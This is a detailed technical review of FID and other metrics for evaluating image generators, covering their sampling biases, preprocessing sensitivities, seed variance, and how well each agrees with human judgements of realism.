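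Scores labelled "COCO FID" can also come from different calculations. *FisherDistill* (2026), which trains fast generators to imitate slower ones, uses two main variants. One compares images generated from 30,000 captions with all 40,504 validation photographs, and the other uses 10,000 captions at a higher resolution. The paper also describes an earlier method, 1.x-Distill, whose FID used images from the slower "teacher" model as the reference. With that reference, a low score means that the new model's images resemble the teacher's, including their faults.

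### Why the prompt has no effect on the score

The captions determine what the generator draws, but FID is calculated from two unlabelled sets of images. Shuffling the 30,000 generated images so that each was paired with the wrong caption would not change the FID. FID also ignores ImageNet labels. If a generator drew a perfect lemon for every "Granny Smith" and a perfect Granny Smith for every "lemon", its FID would be no worse, provided that the test requested both equally often.

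*Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) does not use FID to judge how well its networks follow their conditions, since a network could ignore them and still score well. *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) compared faces generated from 400 text prompts with FFHQ, a broad collection of face photographs without captions, and found that methods that ignored the text achieved low FIDs. Following the prompts can even worsen FID, because they may describe a different mix of faces from the one in the reference set, such as mostly elderly men with beards.

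COCO reduces this second problem because its captions describe the reference photographs. To get a good FID, a model that ignored the captions would need another way to produce a COCO-like mix of scenes. But FID still can't show whether any particular image matches its caption.

Some researchers have added the prompt to the calculation. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) proposes the Fréchet Joint Distance, which attaches features of the label or text to each image's features before calculating the mean and covariance. Shuffling the captions would then change the score, because it changes how the image and text features vary together. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) instead estimates a distance between real and generated images for each prompt and averages the results. The more common solution is to report a second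 number. *FisherDistill*, for example, reports FID, scores from several preference models, and a CLIP score, which measures how well an image's features match those of its text.

### What one number conceals

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, tests how much the limits of the formula matter for real image features. In one experiment, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 random-noise images to match the feature mean and covariance of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images were still unrecognisable to a person, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of 512 real photographs.

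Both figures depend on the small sample. With so few images, two sets of real photographs differ considerably by chance, which is why the real set's FID was so high. Chance differences did not raise the FID of the noise images, because Chen fitted them to the exact photographs used for scoring. No ordinary generator would produce such images by accident, but they show that a low FID is possible without a single recognisable object.

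A second experiment separates the Gaussian assumption from the effects of sampling. Chen constructed artificial features that form two clusters but have the same underlying mean and covariance as real ones. With 2,000 examples in each set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and real features scored 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. Larger samples lowered both scores but did not help distinguish the artificial features from real ones.

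Chen's alternative, ZID, measures how similar the images within each set are to one another. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to check how unusual the original result was. This gives a score for the size of the difference and a probability that chance alone would produce one as large. ZID can also indicate whether the generated images are too similar to one another or too scattered, but not when its components disagree, as they did for the noise images.

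To compare the measures, Chen altered real CIFAR-10 features in eight ways, each at a mild and a severe level, and counted how often each measure gave the severe version the worse score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Change to the features | FID | ZID |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98% | 99% |
| Altered linear correlations | 100% | 100% |
| Noise where real features hardly vary | 100% | 100% |
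| Reduced spread | 27% | 100% |
| Altered nonlinear relationships | 45% | 92% |
| Lopsidedness (skewness) | 50% | 100% |
| Sharper peaks or longer tails (kurtosis) | 52% | 100% |
| Two clusters | 55% | 83% |

FID's results near 50% in the last four rows follow from the formula, because Chen restored the original mean and covariance after making those changes. The 27% for reduced spread is more surprising, since the formula includes spread. It probably arose because each set had only 200 images. Random differences between two small samples raise FID, and shrinking one set towards its mean removes some of that excess. A small effect remained with 2,500 images per set, where real features scored 19.50 unchanged and 19.43 when shrunk by 10%.

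With more images and a stronger loss of diversity, FID worked as intended. Chen generated 5,000 faces at each of several settings of truncation, a GAN control that, like guidance, gives up diversity for fidelity. Measured against untruncated images from the same generator, FID was 5.97 for a second untruncated set and rose to 6.97, 22.13 and 57.89 as truncation tightened. When Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a test based on FID detected the change in 93% of trials, compared with 85% for ZID. Removing whole classes changes the mean and covariance, which are what FID compares.

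A guidance experiment reproduces the earlier ambiguity with a real diffusion model, DiT-XL/2. Chen generated 500 images of each of six ImageNet classes at four guidance settings, where 1 means no guidance, and compared them with photographs of the same class. The table gives the results for class 910, wooden spoons. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

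| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | Direction according to ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.41 | 0.73 | Too scattered |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.69 | 0.54 | Too alike |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.81 | 0.34 | Too alike |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.77 | 0.11 | Too alike |

The first and last settings have practically the same FID. Without guidance, the model covered most of the variety in the photographs, but more than half of its images did not resemble real ones. At the strongest setting, most images were realistic but covered only about a tenth of the photographs. FID cannot distinguish these two failures, partly because it is symmetric, so swapping the real and generated sets would not change its value. ZID gave opposite directions for the two settings in all six classes. The drop in recall also shows the loss of variety, but recall alone would rank the unguided model higher despite its many unrealistic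 images of spoons.

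## How the reference set, sample size, software and seed change FID

FID can change by several points even when the generator stays the same. The score also depends on the reference set, the number of generated images, the software that resizes them, and the random seeds used in training and sampling. Some of these effects are larger than the improvements that papers report.

### Why small samples score worse

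FID uses estimates of the mean and covariance, and errors in these estimates raise the score. Suppose a feature has variance σ² across all the images a generator could produce. Its average over N images then misses the true mean by σ²/N in expected squared error. FID's first term adds up squared differences, so errors in different features cannot cancel. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, give the expected result for N generated and M real images:

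expected first term = true first term + Tr(Σ_g)/N + Tr(Σ_r)/M

Tr(Σ_g) is the total variance of the generated features, so halving the number of images doubles that part of the excess.

Estimating the covariance also adds bias, usually much more than estimating the mean does. For a perfect generator with a single Gaussian feature, it adds about half as much as the mean does. For 2,048 independent features of equal variance, it adds roughly 500 times as much, because each of about 2.1 million covariances has its own error. Correlations between features make the ratio smaller. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of FID based only on the means needs far fewer images, which fits this explanation.

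The bias can remain large even in fairly big samples. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 with 10,000 test images, FID was still about 8.1.

### A bias that differs between generators

Using the same number of images for every generator does not fully solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the score follows this pattern closely:

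FID with N images ≈ FID with infinitely many images + K/N

K depends on the generator. One possible reason is in the first term, where a generator with more varied features has a larger Tr(Σ_g) and so a larger penalty. When Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs, the points for each GAN lay close to a straight line, but the slopes were very different. The FID ranking of two separately trained GANs of identical design even reversed as N changed.

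Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example with 2,048 artificial features in which the usual 50,000 samples give the wrong ranking. The true FIDs were 1123.0 for the first model and 1114.8 for the second, but the estimates were about 1133.7 and 1136.2. The worse model scored better in all 100 trials, and the estimates barely varied, so repeating the calculation would not have exposed the mistake. With 100,000 samples, the order was correct every time. By the formula above, the mean accounts for only about 0.014 of the 10.7 points by which the first model's estimate exceeded its true FID.

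Chong and Forsyth estimate the score for an infinite sample as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images and calculate their features.
2. Calculate FID for 15 random subsets, with sizes spaced evenly from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Plot the scores against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. Read off the line's value at 1/N = 0.

To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were close to the measured scores. They also recommend choosing the starting noise from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do. For BigGAN, an ImageNet generator, this reduced the standard deviation of FID from 0.056 to 0.042.

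The result is still not strictly unbiased, and Bińkowski and colleagues prove that no estimate of FID can be unbiased for all distributions. If a generator mixes two distributions in proportions α and 1 − α, the expected value of any estimate from n images is a polynomial in α. FID is not a polynomial in α, because it includes a standard deviation, which is a square root, so the expected estimate cannot equal FID for every α. Chong and Forsyth accept this but argue that the remaining bias is very small because the points fit the line so well.

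Chong and Forsyth show that the Inception Score, which small samples lower, also has a bias that depends on the generator.

### Real photographs in place of generated ones

Vashist and colleagues used real photographs in place of generated images. They drew random subsets of the ImageNet training set and compared them with statistics from the full set of about 1.2 million images.

| Photographs in the subset | FID | FID × number of photographs |
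|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The last column is nearly constant, as expected if K/N makes up almost the whole score. Extending a line through the first and last results to an infinite sample gives an FID of about 0.03, close to the correct value of zero. The gap of more than three points between two equally perfect "generators" is therefore due to sample size alone.

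Vashist and colleagues conclude that a low FID does not prove good coverage, because even 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of the training set, get a score that would normally count as very strong. The conclusion is correct, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A random subset represents the whole set about as well as its size allows, so it isn't an example of poor coverage. The figures are more useful as a baseline. Under this protocol, a generator that reproduced the training distribution perfectly should score about 0.85 with 50,000 images.

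### Resizing and compression

Shrinking an image for Inception-v3 by keeping only some of its pixels can turn fine detail, such as hair, into jagged edges and false patterns, called aliasing. To prevent this, software should blur the image first, and blur it more for larger reductions. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the image library PIL adjusted the blur correctly, but the resizing functions in the common TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID did not.

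They measured the effect on FFHQ face photographs and on faces generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on those photographs. Both sets of images are 1,024 pixels wide. The first two columns of scores use a reference set resized with PIL's bicubic method.

| Resizing method | Same real photographs | StyleGAN2 faces | StyleGAN2 faces, with the reference resized the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
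| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The second column matters most in practice because researchers often download statistics for the reference set and calculate features only for their own images. If the two calculations resize images differently, the score can more than double. Resizing both sets the same way avoids this, but the last column shows that the score still depends on the resizing method. Cruder methods give slightly better scores, probably because they remove some of the detail in which generated and real faces differ.

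JPEG compression has an even larger effect on small images. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel FFHQ photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with the uncompressed versions. The FID was about 21, although the images looked almost identical. By comparison, StyleGAN2 scored about 3, and recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than 1.

JPEG compression can also improve FID. The church photographs in the LSUN scene dataset had been saved as JPEGs, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them only partly reproduced the compression artifacts. Saving its output as JPEGs at quality 87 improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48.

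Resizing the training photographs also changes what the generator learns. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ photographs reduced to 256 pixels. Its FID was 6.21 when they resized the photographs with PIL's bicubic method and 4.82 when they used the nearest-pixel method. The lower, better score reflects a closer match to worse photographs. They suggest that well-resized photographs keep more detail and are harder to imitate.

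Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a library that standardises resizing and supplies matching reference statistics. They also recommend storing images as PNG files, which are lossless. These precautions matter for other scores too, such as the Kernel Inception Distance (described below), which shifted under the same changes in resizing and compression.

### Training again with another seed

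A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Researchers sometimes generate several sets of images from one network using different seeds and report how much FID varies. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, also varied the training seed, which requires much more computation. They trained several hundred SiT networks, which are closely related to diffusion models, on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

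The main experiment used 25 separately trained networks of one medium-sized design. Each network generated ten sets of images without guidance, with the same code, data and settings throughout. The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438, about 3.2 times as large, between the averages of different networks. Generating more images from one network therefore reduces only the smaller of these two sources of variation.

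Dufour and colleagues separately varied the three main kinds of random choice in training. The standard deviation of FID was 0.336 when they varied the noise added to images during training, 0.294 for the network's initial weights, and 0.221 for the order of the training images. As a control, they repeated training 24 times with all three fixed. Small rounding differences between runs on several processors still changed the weights, typically by 5–6%, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047.

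Larger networks and longer training did not remove the variation. Across four network sizes and up to 2 million training steps, the standard deviation between networks stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. Among the largest networks, the best seed reached the same FID after 1 million steps as the worst seed did after 2 million. A researcher who compares one run of each method could therefore mistake a difference between seeds for training that is twice as fast.

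Choosing the best guidance strength for each combination of seeds lowered the variation in the main experiment from 1.26% to 0.67%. It also changed how the networks ranked. The Spearman correlation between the rankings with and without guidance was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 networks moved by at least five places.

If each FID has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or about 1.8%. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 2% about a quarter of the time, and more than 3.6% about one time in twenty. Dufour and colleagues similarly treat gaps below about 2% as inconclusive and want several training seeds for anything below 3–4%. For a model with an FID of 10, a single run would need to improve the score by almost 0.4 to pass the 3.6% threshold. Averaging over five training seeds per model would reduce the required improvement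 to about 0.16.

These figures apply to one family of networks on one dataset. According to the paper, other designs, text-to-image models and larger training runs may vary more or less. The thresholds also cover only random variation. A consistent error, such as mismatched resizing, can produce a much larger gap, and using more seeds won't remove it.

### What the reference set rewards

In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) tested whether the same improvement in image quality has the same effect on FID for different reference sets. They used one text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and increased the denoising steps from 15 to 50, which generally raised the images' scores from ImageReward, a preference model. For each of six reference sets, they generated one image per reference image, using prompts chosen for that set.

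FID improved with more steps on the two sets of faces but worsened on the three sets of varied photographs. The last two columns of the table show R², the share of the variation in FID that precision or recall alone accounts for.

| Reference set | FID with more steps | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | Improves | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Improves | 0.951 | 0.001 |
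| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | In between | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet | Worsens | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K | Worsens | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO | Worsens | 0.676 | 0.833 |

FID follows precision more closely on faces and recall more closely on varied photographs. Lee and Pak think this is because a varied reference set rewards coverage more than fidelity. With such a set, FID can worsen when extra steps make images cleaner but less varied.

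Lee and Pak describe each set by its density, which is high when images lie close to their neighbours in feature space, and its effective rank, which is high when the features spread out in many directions. Effective rank was about 1,220–1,240 for the face sets and 1,340–1,430 for the others. Density accounted for 70.7% of the differences between sets in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66.1%. The pattern remained when they replaced the Fréchet distance with the Kernel Inception Distance, or Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels.

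These percentages are rough because they come from only six sets. Faces also differ from street scenes in many ways besides density, and the prompts changed along with the reference set, so the model may have responded differently to prompts for faces. No people rated the images. The experiment still shows that a change which improves FID on one standard reference set can worsen it on another. Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated sets such as FFHQ or, for general image generators, reporting density and effective rank alongside FID. The first option is of little use to developers whose models must generate more than faces.

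### Maximum mean discrepancy and KID

Several alternatives keep the comparison with real images but replace the Fréchet distance. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images' features are. It compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

MMD² = average k within generated + average k within real − 2 × average k between the sets

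If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, so the expected result is zero. If generated images resemble one another more than they resemble real ones, the result is positive.

To make the estimate unbiased, the averages within each set must leave out the comparison of an image with itself. With the simplest kernel, which multiplies matching features and adds up the products, including self-comparisons makes MMD² exactly equal to FID's first term, with the same excess of Tr(Σ_g)/N + Tr(Σ_r)/M. Leaving them out removes the excess, but single estimates can then be negative. If both sets contain two images whose only feature has the values 1 and 3, the estimate is 3 + 3 − 2 × 4 = −2, although the sets are identical. Over many samples, the positive and negative errors average out.

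Bińkowski and colleagues used this estimate for the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies the following kernel to the d = 2,048 Inception features:

k(x, y) = ( x·y / d + 1 )³

KID uses a cubic kernel, so it compares skewness as well as means and covariances, and it does not assume that the features are Gaussian. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was close to zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still 8.1 with 10,000.

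KID's main drawback is that it compares every image with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over small samples, and used 100 samples of 1,000 images in their experiments. KID's estimates are unbiased but can be noisy, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that this relatively high variance is why few researchers had adopted it. KID can also miss differences, because, as Chen points out, it is zero for any two distributions that match in mean, covariance and skewness. In Chen's tests with 100 features and 100 images per set, KID detected a 5–25% loss of spread in fewer than a quarter of trials.

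Other kernels can detect differences of any shape, but the commonly used Gaussian kernel requires choosing a width, which sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which combines a Gaussian kernel with CLIP features.

### Monge Inception Distance

Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (MIND) returns to the idea behind the Fréchet distance, the pairing of generated with real values. Finding the best pairing is slow with 2,048 features but easy with one, where sorting is enough. MIND therefore reduces the problem to single numbers:

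1. Choose a random direction in feature space and calculate each image's position along it, which is a weighted sum of its features.
2. Sort the positions of the generated images and those of an equal number of real images.
3. Pair the two lists by rank and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for 100 to 1,000 directions, average the results and multiply by 3 × 2,048.

The multiplication only brings the values close to those of FID. Because MIND pairs the actual values instead of fitting Gaussians, it responds to differences in the distributions' shape. In the earlier example with one feature, a generator with only two outputs had an FID of zero, but the same pairing gave 0.40. With every possible direction and unlimited images, the score is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

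Berthet and colleagues recommend using 5,000 images for MIND, a tenth of the usual number for FID. In their tests on 64-pixel ImageNet images, MIND reliably distinguished generated from real images with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. Once the features had been extracted, MIND was over 100 times faster to calculate than FID and used about a tenth of the memory. If the generator is slow, producing 45,000 fewer images probably saves more time than the faster calculation.

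MIND's advantage over MMD is mostly speed and memory. The two were about equally good at ordering five stages of a training run and at ordering photographs by how strongly the researchers had blurred them, covered them with squares or mixed them with faces. FID did worse on all three distortion tests with 5,000 or more images.

Berthet and colleagues also tried to manipulate the scores. They altered 4,096 copies of one image, without visible changes, so that their features approached the mean and covariance of those of real images. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value and MMD to 12.2%. MIND was harder to manipulate but still fell to 31.1%.

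MIND is also biased. Two random samples of real photographs never match exactly, and squared differences cannot be negative, so even these samples score above zero. Scores can therefore be compared only when they are computed from the same number of images. MIND has so far been tested only on one type of diffusion model and on small images, and Berthet and colleagues did not compare its rankings with human judgements.

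## What Inception features notice and what people notice

KID and MIND replace FID's formula but keep its Inception-v3 features. If the network outputs nearly the same 2,048 numbers for a well-drawn face and a slightly distorted one, no formula applied to those numbers can distinguish the two images. Researchers have therefore compared FID with human judgements and tried features from other networks.

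### What a classifier can ignore

Inception-v3's training rewards features that separate a Granny Smith from a lemon, but it doesn't reward features that capture differences within a class. An apple with two stems is still a Granny Smith, so the extra stem may barely change the features.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) gives more reasons to doubt that these features match human perception. Only a single layer of weighted sums separates the 2,048 numbers from the class scores. The numbers are also averages over the whole image, so they don't record where a pattern appears. Feature sets known to match human perception do record positions, but they have around 6 million numbers, too many to compare distributions reliably.

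Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues almost the opposite, that training for recognition makes features insensitive to texture and sharpness. The two claims are compatible if a classifier uses texture to tell fur from feathers but doesn't need to detect slight smearing in the fur.

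### Which parts of an image affect FID

FID cannot be computed for a single image, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated statistics for 49,999 generated images and then added one more. Just before the final averaging, Inception-v3 represents each feature as an 8-by-8 grid covering the image. The researchers measured how sensitive FID was to small changes in each grid, combined the grids weighted by those sensitivities, and enlarged the result into a heat map. Changes in the bright areas would affect FID most.

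For faces generated by StyleGAN2, the bright areas of the heat maps were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces, so Inception-v3 assigns these images to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard" (a graduation cap), and the heat maps highlight where those objects appear. The maps for generated cats were more sensible because ImageNet has several classes of cat, though some still highlighted objects in the background. As a check, the researchers added noise to either the more important or the less important half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when the noise was in the more important half.

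### A lower FID without better images

If FID depends heavily on objects like seat belts, a developer could lower it by choosing images with the right mix of predicted classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this in two ways without changing the generator. They first selected generated images so that the number in each predicted class matched the number in the real photographs. This lowered FID by about 10%.

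For a stronger test, they generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each a weight. They adjusted the weights to minimise FID, then drew 50,000 images, with repeats, using the weights as probabilities. The table shows the results for StyleGAN2 faces, with Fréchet distances calculated on four sets of features. Only changes within a row are comparable.

| Features | Random images | Predicted classes matched | Weights optimised for FID |
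|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11%) | 1.78 (−66%) |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 5.59 (−9%) | 3.85 (−37%) |
| SwAV, trained on ImageNet without labels | 1.42 | 1.41 (−1%) | 1.24 (−13%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−1%) | 2.64 (−4%) |

The selected images looked no better, although an FID improvement from 5.30 to 1.78 would normally count as a breakthrough. Images with high and low weights contained visible defects in about equal proportions, so the method had not simply discarded the defective ones. FID fell by 42–72% across five datasets. KID fell further, by 88% on the faces, although the researchers had not optimised it.

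A set with the right share of seat belts does resemble the real photographs more closely, but the gain is in coverage of details that few people would care about, and it accounts for most of the score. Nobody rated the selected images, so the claim that the images did not improve rests on the researchers' inspection and on the other networks' features.

### A GAN trained with an ImageNet classifier

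A generator can gain the same advantage by accident. In Projected FastGAN, the network that separates real from generated images uses features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier. Training therefore pushes the generator to match real images in features similar to those used for FID.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces, at a stage of training where the two had roughly equal FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its Fréchet distance on CLIP features was much worse. The researchers did not collect new ratings, but they cite a 2021 preference study by Sauer and colleagues in which Projected FastGAN's faces tended to be worse in quality and less diverse than StyleGAN2's.

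Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still recommend FID for some purposes. Very high values reliably indicate failed training, and FID works well for following a single training run. They also believe, partly from conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generators, that smaller improvements from adjusting the settings of one design usually correspond to better images. FID is less reliable when the designs or training methods differ substantially, as they usually do in published comparisons.

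Later work confirms that FID can improve while the Fréchet distance on another network's features gets worse. Yang and colleagues trained several generators directly to lower the Fréchet distance, and Vashist and colleagues scored the results. Training a generator called JiT-H on Inception features improved its FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but worsened its Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features from 80 to 124. For another generator, pMF-H, both scores improved, with the DINOv2 distance falling from 111 to 68. Optimising for FID therefore doesn't always worsen other measures, but FID alone cannot show whether it has done so in a given case.

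### Forty-one generators compared with human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* is the most extensive comparison of FID with human judgment in this period. It covers 41 generators, each trained on only one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces or LSUN photographs of bedrooms. The generators include GANs, diffusion models and several other designs, and most produced 100,000 images.

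The researchers recruited 1,036 participants through Prolific, an online platform, and at least 25 people assessed each generator. After 40 practice images, each participant judged whether 200 images were real or generated. Half were real. Participants learned the correct answer after every choice and earned a small bonus for correct answers. This produced more than 207,000 judgements. A higher error rate means that a generator's images are more realistic.

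Diffusion models had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, while the FFHQ comparison was inconclusive because it included only one diffusion model. FID often gave a different order:

| Dataset | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
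| LSUN-Bedroom | ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| FFHQ | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% |
| FFHQ | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 25.5% |

The error rates have standard errors of about 1 to 2 percentage points, so these differences are far too large to be due to chance. On the three datasets other than CIFAR-10, no common metric calculated on Inception features correlated strongly with the error rates.

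Error rates measure fidelity, whereas FID also responds to coverage, so the two should disagree to some extent. The researchers tested whether lower diversity could explain the poor FIDs of realistic diffusion models, but it did not explain the overall pattern. GigaGAN, for example, had less variety within its ImageNet classes than most diffusion models but a better FID. Participants also did not seem to mistake unusual images for fakes. On ImageNet and FFHQ, the rarity of a real photograph did not correlate with how many people called it fake.

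FID favors GANs, perhaps partly because StyleGAN-XL, Projected GAN and Diffusion-Projected GAN use ImageNet classifiers in training. On LSUN-Bedroom, the Spearman correlation between the FID and human rankings is −0.17 for all eight generators and 0.54 without the two projected GANs. Six generators are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study did not test this explanation.

### DINOv2 features

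The researchers then calculated the same metrics with eight other networks and recommended DINOv2. This network learned from 142 million images by predicting its output for one view of an image from another view of the same image. The score called FD-DINOv2 uses FID's formula but replaces Inception's features with DINOv2's. Heat maps showed that DINOv2's features responded to both the main objects and the structure of the whole image.

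Spearman correlations computed from the published scores and error rates compare each metric's ranking of the generators with the human ranking.

| Dataset | Generators | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

DINOv2 features match human judgments much better than Inception features do for ImageNet and bedroom images, but not for faces. InsGen's faces had the second-highest human error rate but ranked sixth of nine on FD-DINOv2. Efficient-vdVAE had the least convincing faces in the study, with an error rate of 8.8%. Its FD-DINOv2 score was still almost the same as StyleGAN2-ada's (514.2 and 514.8), although StyleGAN2-ada had an error rate of 21.5%.

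The ImageNet result for FID depends partly on a version of DiT-XL-2 with very strong guidance. People found its images the most realistic (33.0%), but the images varied little within each class. Its FID was the worst, at 17.24. Without this generator, FID's correlation is 0.14, still close to zero. FD-DINOv2 ranked the strongly guided version second, even though its images were much less varied than the standard version's. The researchers accept that FD-DINOv2 puts more weight on fidelity than on diversity.

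They also chose DINOv2 after comparing nine networks on the same human data, so some of its advantage may be specific to these generators. Other networks also did well, including a large CLIP model and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, but SwAV and a smaller CLIP model, CLIP-B/32, did not. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used this type of smaller CLIP model to check their results, which makes that check somewhat weaker. A modern classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet had the same narrow focus on single objects as Inception-v3, so more classes alone did not solve the problem.

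When computed on the same network's features, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance used for KID ranked the generators almost identically. In this study, the choice of features therefore affected the rankings much more than the choice between these two distances.

Vashist and colleagues found the same gap between two of these generators in 2026. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 had FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but FD-DINOv2 scores of 318 and 109. Among newer generators, Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but a worse FD-DINOv2 (213 against 139). These FD-DINOv2 scores come from a larger DINOv2 model than the 2023 study used, so they are not comparable with its figures. Vashist and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so their results confirm that the two metrics disagree but not that people would agree with FD-DINOv2.

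They also criticise FD-DINOv2 because it still fits Gaussians and gives only one number. Priming-L, which makes an image in one step, gets a better (lower) FD-DINOv2 score than DiT-XL/2 with 250 steps (88 against 109). DiT-XL/2 does better on both of their own measures, which use the distances between generated images and the nearest real ones. Without human ratings, this too shows only that the metrics disagree.

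### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the features and the formula. Their CMMD, published in 2024, applies the maximum mean discrepancy to CLIP features, with a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 10

The kernel is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart. The researchers multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, so they expected its features to represent complex scenes better than features learned from about a million ImageNet photographs with one main object each.

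The human comparison used two settings of Muse, a text-to-image model that fills in an image over several rounds. One setting ran all 24 rounds for the basic image and all 8 for sharpening it, while the other stopped after 20 and 3 rounds, respectively. Three raters compared the two outputs for each of 1,633 prompts and chose the one that looked better.

| | Full Muse | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
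| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower values are better for all three metrics, so only CMMD matched the raters. This is strong evidence that FID can be wrong about an obvious difference, but weak evidence that CMMD is generally right, because it is a single comparison between two settings of one model and a random choice would have matched the raters half the time. FID also favoured every early stopping point the researchers tried, so the example was a particularly bad case for it. The ratings and the scores came from different prompts, since the researchers calculated FID, KID and CMMD on COCO captions.

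KID, which does not fit Gaussians, also gave the wrong setting the best score. This suggests that FID's error came mainly from the Inception features or the COCO reference set, not from the Gaussian assumption.

In the refinement test, *Rethinking FID* scored Muse's images after each of the eight sharpening rounds. The images improved visibly and CMMD fell steadily, but FID rose. The paper repeated the test on the last few of Stable Diffusion's 100 denoising steps. CMMD improved throughout, while FID worsened over the final two steps. Both metrics had improved during the early steps, when the images were still very noisy.

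For the distortion test, they converted Muse's images into codes with VQGAN, a network that represents an image as a grid of entries from a fixed list. They then replaced some codes at random and converted the results back into images. Replacing 20% of the codes visibly damaged the images, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Heusel and colleagues had found that FID worsened with blur and pixel noise, so its response depends on the type of damage.

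### Why more denoising steps can raise FID

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) offer another explanation for results like those of the refinement test. They split the distance between the paired points of the two Gaussians into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the FID.

They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with COCO as the reference set. At 50 denoising steps the FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24% of it. To interpret the direction, they used CLIP to find COCO photographs that matched opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene, and compared the Inception features of the two groups. Of the 24 contrasts they tried, simplicity of composition matched the direction best.

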